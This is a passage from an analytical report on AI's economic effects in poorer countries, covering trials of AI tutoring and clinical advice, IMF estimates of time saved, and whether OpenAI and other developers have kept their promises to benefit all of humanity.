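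Both kinds of owner asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. For example, an adviser might suggest both a price cut and a new product. An owner who knows her costs can tell that the price cut would ruin her business, while a less experienced one may try it. A newer model would probably make fewer bad suggestions, but owners would still have to choose which suggestions to follow.

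### Tutoring in schools

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial of AI tutoring in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo State. The trial drew 1,328 volunteers aged about 15, and a lottery gave 657 of them a place. These students stayed after school for 90 minutes twice a week for six weeks and practised English in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor instead of just giving answers.

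Students with a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those without one, a gain that would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. Students with a place also did better in the ordinary English exam, which covered the whole year's material.

The team equates the gain in English with 1.5 years of ordinary schooling. This implies that Nigerian students normally gain only about 0.16 standard deviations a year, so the improvement is smaller than "1.5 years" suggests.

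The programme cost about $48 per student, and each additional student would have cost $9. The team estimates that the benefits from higher wages would be at least 161 times the cost. This estimate is fragile because it assumes that what students learned in six weeks will raise their pay throughout a 40-year career.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Only 64% of the students with a place and 50% of those without one took the final test, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The effect remained positive when the team allowed for this. One large school had a third of the places. Excluding it reduced the effect on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations.

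Students in the programme also got about 13 hours of extra English practice. The World Bank's *Addressing the learning crisis with generative AI* acknowledges that it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the teachers, prompts and lesson plans.

A more recent trial in Sierra Leone avoids the problem of additional teaching time. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. Half the classes used Gemini in about half of their normal lessons for eight weeks. Teachers in both groups had the same training. The students used Gemini 2.5 Pro and later Gemini 3.0 Pro, both much stronger than GPT-4.

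Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be between 0.03 and 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The difference also includes any effect of working in pairs on a tablet or computer, which the other classes did not do.

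In both countries, the students who started ahead gained the most. Google and Fab AI's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above the average, and only about 0.06 for one who started one standard deviation below it. In Nigeria, students from better-off homes also gained more, and some of the poorer students had little or no experience with computers before the programme. AI tutoring could therefore help a poor country catch up while widening the gaps between its students.

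How students use the AI matters too. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Ghana in which students used a mathematics tutor on a phone for an hour a week and gained 0.36 standard deviations. They also cite a study in Türkiye which found that AI could harm long-term learning if students used it as a crutch. A student who copies answers may not learn to solve problems alone.

### Help for health workers

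In Kenya, clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for one, provide much of the basic medical care. Penda Health, a network of private clinics in Nairobi, built a tool for them called AI Consult. It reads the officer's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means the AI has detected a possible danger, such as an unsuitable drug, and the officer must read the warning before going on.

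*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Independent doctors read the notes from a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Staff from Penda and OpenAI co-wrote the study.

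In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at Penda to test whether patients recovered better (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed emergency care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

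Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers allowed for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures but not a small improvement. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would require more than 100,000 patients.

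The tool may still pay for itself. The model cost 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. These figures exclude the cost of building the tool and running the computerised records it reads.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AI advice at two clinics in Nigeria. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic doctors who later read some of the notes preferred the treatment plans written with AI, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. These results cast doubt on studies that rely on written notes.

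AI can evidently improve the written notes on a case more than it improves the care. This is a reason for caution about the fall in errors at Penda, because doctors judged those errors from notes too. Laboratory tests in the Nigerian study also suggest this. Abaluck and colleagues report that the AI led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without finding significantly more of these conditions.

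Preparation may partly explain the difference between the two clinic networks. Penda's prompts included local clinical guidelines, and its staff spent months adjusting when the warnings appeared. In *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model could help without such preparation, since many clinics keep no records that could be used to adapt one.

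A better model would not solve every problem. At Penda, a panel of doctors rated 92% of a sample of red warnings as at least mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed only 20% of them fully and ignored 23%.

### What the trials needed

Using a chatbot costs little compared with the people and equipment that make it useful.

| Trial | Staff and training | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Otis and colleagues, Kenya | Business owners used the adviser themselves | Phones with WhatsApp |
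| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | Teachers with three days' training, plus monitors | Computer labs, with one machine for every two students |
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | Mathematics teachers with five to six hours' training | A tablet or computer for every two students |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Clinical officers, supported by Penda's own quality and technology teams | Computerised patient records and an internet connection |
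| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Health workers with about three years' training | Computerised patient records |

In Edo State, the chatbot was free, while lesson plans and other content cost about $15 of the $48 spent per student. Penda had used computerised records since 2017. When it first offered AI advice in 2024, officers had to press a button to get it, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The later version checks every visit automatically.

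These requirements also limit how far the results apply. The World Bank team chose schools that already had computer labs, and Penda's clinics are in and around Nairobi. A village school without electricity could not run the same programme, and a rural clinic that keeps records on paper could not use AI Consult. But such a clinic might gain more from good advice than Penda's clinics did, because Penda already checked its officers' work closely and had fewer mistakes to prevent.

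### How much working time does AI save?

No trial can show how AI affects a whole economy. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), instead estimate the value of the working time that AI saves:

Value of time saved = number of AI conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

Some estimates of the gains from AI start from samples of a million Claude conversations, which Anthropic sorts by task and, where possible, by country. Claude estimates how long each task would take with and without AI. It estimates, for example, that changing existing software takes 3.54 hours without AI and about 18 minutes with it, so a conversation saves 3.24 hours. At an American programmer's wage of $51 an hour, the time saved is worth $165. If a programmer elsewhere earned $5 an hour, the same time would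 be worth $16.

To include other chatbots, Fan and Nguyen assume that people have 200 million Claude conversations a week and that Claude has a quarter of the market, which makes 800 million conversations a week in total. They value the time saved at each country's own wages. For February 2026, this comes to $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the combined GDP of the 86 countries in the main sample.

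Nearly all of this gain is in rich countries:

| Countries | Value of time saved, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| High-income | 4.2% |
| Middle-income | about 0.6% |
| Low-income | 0.1% |

The shares differ so much mainly because people in poorer countries use AI much less. Low wages make each saved hour worth less there, but they do not explain the gap because GDP is also lower, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

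The total is very uncertain, ranging from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion under other plausible assumptions about Claude's use and market share. The method counts every conversation at its full estimated value, even if the user discarded the answer or spent the time saved resting. It leaves out what people pay for AI and what workers lose if AI replaces them. China is missing because Anthropic does not operate there.

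The calculation probably overstates the gap between countries. It assumes that all AI use is distributed across countries in the same way as Claude use, although other chatbots are relatively more popular in many poorer countries. Even if AI use in low-income countries were five times as high as the paper assumes, the gain there would be only about 0.5% of GDP.

Fan and Nguyen also measure which workers save time within each country. Their index is 0 when the time saved is spread across occupations in proportion to employment, and approaches 1 when nearly all of it goes to the best-paid occupations. The index is 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up less than 5% of workers.

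Part of this contrast may come from how Anthropic filters the data. To protect privacy, it hides tasks that appear only a few times in a country's sample. In countries with few Claude users, this removes rarer tasks and leaves common ones such as programming. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, every visible conversation belonged to a single group of occupations.

Even so, the concentration is probably real. Mahler and colleagues report that technology workers and teachers account for nearly three-quarters of AI use in middle-income countries, while use in high-income countries is spread over many more jobs. The concentration may also be easing, since the index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months.

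The index fell faster in countries where English is an official language. Fan and Nguyen suggest that AI models contain more information about these countries' laws, school curricula and business practices because the documents are in English. If so, a model that is fluent in Khmer could still be of little use to a Cambodian office worker who asks about a local tax form.

### Will poorer countries catch up or fall further behind?

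Economists call it convergence when poorer countries grow faster than richer ones and catch up, and divergence when the gap widens. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. In 1800 most countries were poor, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far richer than the rest.

UNDP expects AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries again unless governments act, because poorer countries are less able to use AI and more vulnerable to disruption from it. In Asia and the Pacific, fewer than one in five rural residents can do a simple calculation in a spreadsheet. Women's jobs are about twice as likely as men's to be highly exposed to automation (4.7% against 2.4%). These figures show that countries and people are unequally prepared, but they do not measure how far incomes will diverge.

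*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a 2020 IMF paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues, models a rich country and a poor country where robots (a term that includes AI) can replace workers. In the model, higher wages give firms in the rich country more reason to use robots, so they gain more when robots improve. Their higher profits attract investment that might otherwise have gone to the poor country. The poor country's exports, which rely on cheap labour, also lose value relative to its imports.

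The result depends on how easily robots replace people. If robots mostly make workers more productive, investment can raise wages in the poor country too. The economic model also leaves out much of what a language model can do for someone who has never had expert advice.

AI currently helps most with work done on a computer. About 57% of workers in low-income countries are in agriculture, compared with 3% in high-income countries, according to an essay on the website Under Development. If AI made office work 20% more productive, total output would rise by 10% in a rich country where office work is half of output, and by 2% in a poor country where it is a tenth.

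Even people with the same job title may gain less from AI in a poorer country. Mahler and colleagues point out that jobs there often involve fewer tasks that AI can do. An accountant in Malawi may spend much of the day on paper receipts that an American accountant gets as digital files.

Low wages protect some jobs from automation, but they also mean that firms gain less from it. For the eight-hour job priced earlier, a $9.90 agent can save an American employer hundreds of dollars and still cost more than a worker in Uganda. Even if the agent did that job for $1, it would save a Ugandan employer only $3.

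AI advice could be worth more in poorer countries, because many people there have nobody else to ask. Agweyu and colleagues put the number of physicians in sub-Saharan Africa at about 0.3 per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Suppose AI raises the share of correct diagnoses from 60% to 80% for a health worker with no doctor nearby, and from 92% to 95% for a doctor. The health worker gains much more.

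This is the strongest reason to expect poorer countries to catch up, but the trials only partly support it. Students in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, who had few good teachers, learned more with AI. In health care, better advice from AI has not yet measurably improved people's health. In the Kenyan business trial, the owners who most needed advice did worse when they got it from AI.

Less experienced workers can gain the most when their task is narrow and they can use the AI's answer directly. Fan and Nguyen cite a call-centre study in which AI raised productivity by 15% on average, and by more for less skilled workers. AI advice on running a business is harder to use because the owner has to judge it and then carry it out. *Under Development* describes an experiment in which Indian textile firms got free consulting in person. Productivity rose by 17%, but slowly, and most firms had not adopted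 the same freely available methods on their own.

When a business in a poorer country pays for AI, part of the money goes to a developer abroad. This hardly matters if the service is cheap compared with its benefit, as at Penda, where a useful second opinion costs 4 cents per patient.

A poorer country can lose income when foreign AI replaces local workers. Suppose a firm in Accra pays a clerk $200 a month and replaces her with a foreign AI service that costs $100. The firm gains $100 a month, but the clerk loses $200. Ghana as a whole loses the $100 paid to the foreign provider each month until she finds other work that pays at least $100 a month.

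Together, these effects make the income gap between rich and poor countries more likely to widen than narrow as long as AI mainly helps with office work. But the time savings measured so far would widen it only slightly. Suppose average income is $50,000 in a rich country and $1,000 in a poor one. If all the time saved became income, these averages would rise to $52,100 and $1,001, so the rich country would be 52 times as rich instead of 50.

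The two countries would diverge as countries did in the nineteenth century only if the rich one gained more from AI year after year. If AI added one percentage point more to the rich country's annual growth than to the poor country's, the rich country would be about 82 times as rich as the poor one after 50 years. Nobody can yet measure whether AI will have such a lasting effect on growth.

### Jobs that depend on foreign customers

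Low wages protect workers much less when their customers are abroad. An employer in Manila compares the price of AI with a Philippine wage, but an American bank that uses a Philippine call centre compares it with the centre's fee. Suppose the centre charges $12 for each hour an employee works, and the employee settles six enquiries in that time. Each enquiry then costs the bank $2. If an AI model could settle an enquiry in ten short exchanges, the bank would pay about 24 cents even with Claude Fable 5.2, or somewhat more once the model rereads earlier messages.

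The owner of a Philippine firm that automates its own office gains from the lower costs and may expand. But if a foreign customer, such as a bank, uses AI instead of buying services from the Philippines, the customer keeps the saving and the country loses export income with nothing in return.

The Philippine outsourcing industry kept growing in the first years after ChatGPT's release in 2022. One possible reason is that companies continued to move work there from more expensive countries, even if they needed fewer people overall.

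AI can help a call centre win business at first. If each employee handles 15% more calls, the centre needs 13% fewer people for the same number of calls. It can then lower its prices and attract companies that used to answer calls in their own countries. Employment grows if the new calls require more workers than AI saved. Winning new business no longer protects jobs once AI can settle most calls without a person.

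The loss of jobs may affect young people first, because they often start office work in call centres and junior programming jobs. UNDP reports that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 5% in occupations highly exposed to AI. The damage is easy to miss when companies stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

### People who never use AI

People can benefit from AI without using it themselves. Penda's patients never see AI Consult, but they would benefit if it helped clinical officers give better care. A farmer can copy a neighbour who got good advice from a chatbot, and customers can pay lower prices if AI cuts a shop's costs.

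New medicines could help far more people. A malaria vaccine or an antibiotic discovered with AI would work just as well in a village without electricity, if a health worker could deliver it. AI might also lower the cost of developing drugs enough to make it worthwhile to study diseases that mainly affect the poor. A company that expects to earn $300 million from a drug will not spend $500 million to develop it, but it might spend $200 million.

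Discovery is only part of the time it takes to develop a new drug. Suppose finding a promising drug takes four years, and trials in people and approval take another eight. If AI cuts the search to one year, the drug arrives after nine years instead of twelve. AI can also help plan trials and find volunteers, but doctors still need time to see whether patients recover and whether side effects appear.

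Even an approved medicine can take years to reach poorer countries. Drug combinations that control HIV became standard treatment in rich countries in 1996 and cost more than $10,000 a year. Most patients in Africa went without them until cheap generic versions and foreign aid became available. In 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered one such combination to a medical charity for about $350 a year.

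Patients may also lack the rest of the care they need. About 90% of women with breast cancer in the United States survive for five years, compared with about 40% in South Africa, according to Under Development. AI that finds tumours earlier can do little to close that gap where chemotherapy drugs are scarce and few hospitals have radiotherapy machines. A midwife can use an AI-assisted ultrasound scan to spot a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother still has to reach a surgeon in time.

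Tools developed elsewhere may also fail in the places that need them most. *Under Development* cites a system for detecting tuberculosis that flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays in a South African screening study. A skin-disease app had a reported accuracy of about 70% on its developers' data. When researchers tested it on dark skin in Uganda, its first five suggestions included the right diagnosis in only 17% of cases.

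### Which gains are measured?

The gains in test scores are the best established, though nobody yet knows how long they last. The savings on antibiotics at Penda were also measured, but they are small. Fan and Nguyen's estimate, in the trillions, is of time saved, which may not become income. Higher lifetime wages for the Nigerian students, faster national growth and new medicines for poor patients are all forecasts.

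The measurements also lag behind the technology. The Kenyan and Nigerian trials that reported results for businesses, schools and Penda's patients used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and even the Gemini models used in Sierra Leone are about a year old. All of these trials tested AI that gives advice or explanations, whereas the largest forecasts of both gains and job losses depend on agents that do the work themselves.

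## Have developers kept their promise to benefit all of humanity?

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and other developers have made similar promises. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so a defender could argue that it is too early to judge the promise. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI policy advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, notes that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. OpenAI also presents its current products as part of the mission, so it is fair to ask what they have done for people in poorer countries.

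### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI (2015) launched as a non-profit that aimed to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders". It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and promised to share any patents with the world.

In its Charter, OpenAI also committed to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses of AGI that unduly concentrate power. It said its "primary fiduciary duty", meaning an obligation to put someone else's interests first, was to humanity. It also promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did.

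*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) sets the goal of putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". His promises also go beyond access. He wants everyone to have easy-to-use AI "with a lot of compute power", and he wants democratic processes, not just developers, to shape key decisions about AI.

In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) commits to making its technology "freely and safely accessible". The agenda covers safety laws, schools, jobs and data centres, mostly in the United States, and has no proposals specifically for poorer countries. OpenAI points out that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, but this is weak evidence of global reach. Most American workers also earn less than $100,000, so the same could be true of a service with no users outside the United States.

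### How the wording changed

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the missions in OpenAI's annual tax filings. In its filings for every year through 2023, OpenAI wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and described itself as free of any need to make a financial return. The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, omits both statements and gives the mission only as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

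Critics mostly objected that the new version no longer mentions safety, but the removal of the word "evenly" may matter more to poorer countries. If AI made every American $1,000 a year better off and every Ugandan $1, the new wording would still fit because everyone would benefit, even though the benefits would be uneven.

OpenAI says it changed the wording "to serve the same goal", but Altman's newer phrase, "as many people as possible", sets a different target from benefiting all of humanity. A company can move toward the newer target by adding hundreds of millions of users in India and Brazil without ever reaching Malawi.

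The wording of OpenAI's founding announcement has also changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it on the day of publication with the words "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same version. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends at "as possible". By including "safely", the original promise allowed for limits on access where safety required them.

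Desmarais compared the Charter with the April principles in *OpenAI just changed its principles* and found that the principles leave out the Charter's pledge to stop and help a safer project. OpenAI has not withdrawn that pledge, though, and the Charter is still on its website.

### From non-profit to public benefit corporation

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. It capped investors' returns, and the cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap was to go to the non-profit.

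OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation still appoints all the company's directors and can replace them, which gives it much more control than a 26% stake alone would.

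Suppose an early investor put in $10 million and the stake grew to $3 billion. Under a cap of 100 times the original investment, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the non-profit would have received $2 billion. Now the investor keeps the full $3 billion. The Foundation has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which replaces some of what it gave up.

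Not For Private Gain considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, but acknowledges that it also gave the Foundation a large stake, now worth close to $200 billion, which lets it spend more in the near term and start sooner. However, the Foundation now has a weaker claim on the profits if OpenAI becomes extraordinarily successful, which is when a promise to share AGI's benefits would matter most.

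### Which promises are binding?

| Promise | Status | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| The OpenAI Foundation's charitable purpose: AGI that benefits all of humanity | Legal duty | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| The OpenAI company's duty to advance the same mission | Legal duty, usually balanced against profit | The Foundation, large shareholders and, in part, the two attorneys general |
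| OpenAI's 2018 Charter | Company policy that the attorneys general require OpenAI to publish | The attorneys general, in part |
| OpenAI's April principles and June agenda | Company policy | Nobody outside OpenAI |
| Anthropic: AI for "the long-term benefit of humanity" | Legal purpose, balanced against profit | Large shareholders |
| Google DeepMind: to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Slogan | Nobody |
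| Microsoft: to empower every person and organisation on the planet | Slogan | Nobody |
| Meta: "The Future Is for Everyone" | Slogan, from an essay by Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody |

OpenAI's promise has the firmest legal basis. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's founding documents, which commit the non-profit to its mission and rule out "the private gain of any person". The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained 20 commitments from OpenAI before they allowed it to restructure.

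The most important rule, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), is that OpenAI's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on questions of safety and security. The rule does not cover ordinary business decisions, such as what to charge in Uganda or how well ChatGPT should work in Amharic, so directors may weigh profit when making them.

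None of the 20 commitments sets a target for prices, languages or users in poorer countries. One requires the Foundation to hold its charitable assets for the benefit of Californians.

By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had rated 5 of the 20 commitments as met, 8 as presumably met, and the other 7 as doubtful, partly met, unclear or not yet due. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and the first was due soon after. A report with figures on use by country and income would be more useful than another statement of principles.

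Anthropic's founding documents state a public purpose, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company helps choose its directors. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic for neglecting its purpose. A nurse in Malawi who owns no shares could not sue on these grounds, even though the company is meant to benefit all of humanity.

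### Where the OpenAI Foundation's money goes

The OpenAI Foundation set a goal in March 2026 of spending at least $1 billion over the following year, and in August it said it was well on its way. The $1 billion is about 0.5% of its $200 billion stake in OpenAI. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. The rule does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, but at that rate it would spend $10 billion a year.

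The Foundation has started slowly partly because most of its wealth is in shares of a privately held company, so it cannot easily spend that wealth. It also made its first full-time hires only in March. But The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that the Foundation had already committed $25 billion to health research and AI safety measures without saying how quickly it would spend the money.

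Most of the large grants it has announced are for work in the United States:

| Grant | Amount | Where the work takes place |
|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, 2025 and 2026 | $100 million | American community organisations |
| Alzheimer's research | more than $100 million | Six American research institutions |
| Common Health Coalition | $100 million | American health care, starting with hepatitis C in four states |
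| Weather and crop-disease forecasts | $60 million | South and Southeast Asia and East Africa |
| Public services in cities, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million in total | Open to cities worldwide |

American organisations were due to receive about five times as much as the project for farmers in poorer countries. This comparison excludes the cities programme, which the Rockefeller Foundation announced in October and whose money could go anywhere. The figures for the community fund come partly from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), and Makanju's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* describes the hepatitis programme.

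This comparison is too harsh in one respect. Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia, and more than 60% of people with dementia live in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Health Organization. If the research leads to a treatment these patients can afford, they could gain more from it than from many local projects.

The community fund is harder to defend as a benefit to all of humanity. *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming* (Vota, 2026) praises it for giving unrestricted money to small organisations that large donors usually overlook. But applicants in the 2025 round had to be in the United States and work mainly there. Vota argues that a Kenyan health charity of the same size could have used the money just as well, and American donors have long had legal procedures for paying foreign charities.

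The Foundation's more recent announcements focus more on work abroad. The project for farmers, the cities programme and a programme on using AI by voice all date from September or October 2026. If this continues, the Foundation's second year could be much more international than its first.

### Which programmes have reached people?

The largest programmes for poorer countries are recent, and their headline numbers are targets.

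| Programme | Money | Target | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for farmers (OpenAI Foundation) | $60 million | 100 million farmers in three years | Announced in September 2026 |
| Horizon 1000 (OpenAI and the Gates Foundation) | $50 million, partly in technology and support | 1,000 African clinics and nearby communities by 2028 | Launched in January 2026, starting in Rwanda |
| Joint language commitment (60 organisations) | No shared budget announced | 3.4 billion people within five years | Governance unsettled at launch |
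| Project Vaani (funded by Google) | No figure given | More than 150,000 hours of Indian speech | Collection under way |

OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes how the first programme should work. Researchers at two American universities will help national weather services adapt AI models to predict, for example, when the monsoon will start. Other organisations will turn the forecasts into advice and send it by text message, voice or chatbot. Farmers can then avoid planting after a false start to the rains, when the dry spell that follows could kill the crop.

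The grant comes to 60 cents per farmer, or 20 cents a year. That could be enough, because AI weather models need far less computing power than older ones, and governments will do much of the delivery. But reaching 100 million farmers is a long way off. FarmerChat, an existing app that will carry some of the forecasts, has about 2.1 million users.

This programme is supported by better evidence than most. The Foundation cites several randomised trials in which farmers who received timely forecasts changed what they planted and when, which can raise their incomes and reduce crop losses. Those trials tested earlier forecasting projects, so the new programme still needs its own evaluation. Many farmers could benefit without using a frontier model, since the forecasts come from specialised weather models.

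Horizon 1000 aims to bring AI tools to primary care clinics. OpenAI and the Gates Foundation are contributing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, an average of $50,000 per clinic. *OpenAI And Gates Foundation Launch Horizon 1000* (Chowdhry, 2026) describes the project as a pilot. AI advice in Kenyan clinics has not measurably improved patients' recovery, so to show whether it worked, the pilot would have to measure patients' health as well as count the clinics that have the software.

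The language commitment is the most ambitious of these promises. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation among the signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The signatories plan to collect language data, share it under open licences, build tools with it and measure progress.

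Bad translation can be dangerous. Pollard (2026), in *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*, gives an example from the foundation's annual report. A pregnant woman in Malawi might tell a chatbot that her water has broken, and the model could translate this as "thrown away water". Pollard also reports that a secretariat will track each signatory's commitments.

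How the group measures progress will matter a great deal. In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the signatories say AI should work well enough for speakers to do what matters to them. If the group instead counted every language in which a chatbot can produce a few sentences, it could declare success even if the woman in Malawi still got a wrong answer.

Developers have promised that some programmes will reach millions or billions of people, but those programmes do not have results yet. The best-evaluated projects are far smaller. Google's tutoring trial in Sierra Leone and the studies of Penda Health's AI tool in Nairobi have measured results for thousands of people.

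### Five readings of the promise

"Benefits all of humanity" can mean at least five things, and the verdict depends on which one a reader has in mind.

| Reading | Measure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone may use it | Share of the world's people who live in countries that a developer serves | Mostly kept. About four-fifths live where OpenAI offers ChatGPT. |
| Everyone can afford it | Price as a share of income in each country, including a phone and data | Partly kept for smaller models, which are free to people who are already online. Not kept for frontier models, which cost too much in all but the richest countries. |
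| People everywhere do use it | Share of people who use AI, by country and income | Not kept so far. About 19% of working-age people use generative AI, and the rate is 1.8 times as high in the Global North as in the Global South. |
| Everyone ends up better off | Randomised trials, then long-term data on income, health and learning | Unproven. Students have learned more, but patients' recovery and average business profits have not measurably improved. |
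| Everyone shares in ownership and decisions | Who owns the shares, and who appoints the directors | Not kept. A charity owns part of OpenAI on humanity's behalf, but the public has no vote in it. |

The eight countries missing from the list of countries where ChatGPT is available have about 1.7 billion people, 1.4 billion of them in China. OpenAI could not easily serve China even if it wanted to, because the Chinese government blocks ChatGPT. Anthropic excludes a longer list of countries, with about a quarter of the world's people.

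Companies usually cite numbers of users, which bear on the third reading. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* reports that 1 billion people use ChatGPT. That is a lot for a four-year-old product, but only about an eighth of humanity. It is also unclear whether the gap between rich and poor countries is shrinking. The Center for Global Development notes that it seemed to shrink in ChatGPT's data from 2024 to 2025, but widened in Microsoft's more recent figures.

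Some of this gap comes from a lack of power lines and mobile networks in countries such as Malawi, which AI companies are not responsible for building. Comparing only people who are already online is a fairer test of the companies' work, and the gap among them is smaller. Income and schooling explain some of what remains, but prices, language support and product design probably do too, and developers can change those.

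The fourth reading is closest to the ordinary meaning of "benefit", and a company could fully keep its promise under the first three readings but break it under this one. It is also the hardest to test, because people can gain from AI without using it, or use it every day and still lose their jobs to it.

OpenAI's own statements invite the fifth reading, though it may seem too demanding. The company promised in 2018 to avoid concentrating power, and Altman now wants democratic processes to shape key decisions. But the only elected officials with a formal role in enforcing the mission are the attorneys general of two American states. OpenAI's leadership is not purely American: David Vélez, one of the directors who joined its boards in July, was born in Colombia and founded a bank that serves millions of Brazilians. However, he does not represent Colombians or Brazilians on the boards, and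 they cannot vote him out.

### What critics say

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* argues that AI can be widely available and still centrally controlled. Altman describes a choice between a future in which a few companies hold the power of AI and one in which people hold it, but he leaves out a market with many competing providers. On his account, OpenAI could supply AI to the whole world, remain at the centre and still call the result decentralised.

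If every school in a country used ChatGPT for free, the country would have excellent access by most measures, but OpenAI would still choose the model, set the usage limits and decide when the free offer ends. The US government could also interrupt the service, as it interrupted Anthropic's in June. The Decoder doubts that AI companies can leave decisions to democratic processes while spending millions on political lobbying.

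Meta's history shows how giving away access can go wrong. Zuckerberg's essay promises everyone a powerful personal AI. In a reply published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Brendan Luyt recalls that Zuckerberg made a similar case in 2015 for subsidising access to Facebook in developing countries. Luyt thinks Facebook benefited most, because it gained new markets. United Nations investigators documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar.

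The comparison is limited because a chatbot can explain a medicine or correct a student's English much better than the subsidised version of Facebook could. But Luyt's example is a good reason to count harms as well as users, especially in languages for which a company employs few moderators.

Another complaint is about the data that poorer communities contribute. E.M. Lewis-Jong, who runs the data-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective, told Pollard that the "original sin" of many AI tools was training on text scraped from the internet. People whose writing helped build a model had no say in its use and own no part of it. The language commitment promises consent and local ownership, which would be an improvement if the signatories wrote them into their contracts.

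### How developers can reply

Developers can argue that they need revenue from rich customers to give AI away to everybody else. Subscriptions could plausibly pay for a free small model, but not for a free frontier one. If ChatGPT's roughly 50 million subscribers paid an average of $20 a month, they would bring in $1 billion a month. At API prices, 20 short exchanges a day with GPT-6 Luna cost 18 cents a month, so serving 850 million free users would cost about $150 million a month, compared with about $12 billion for GPT-6.2 Astra. The true figures will differ, since some subscribers pay less and OpenAI's own costs are below its API prices.

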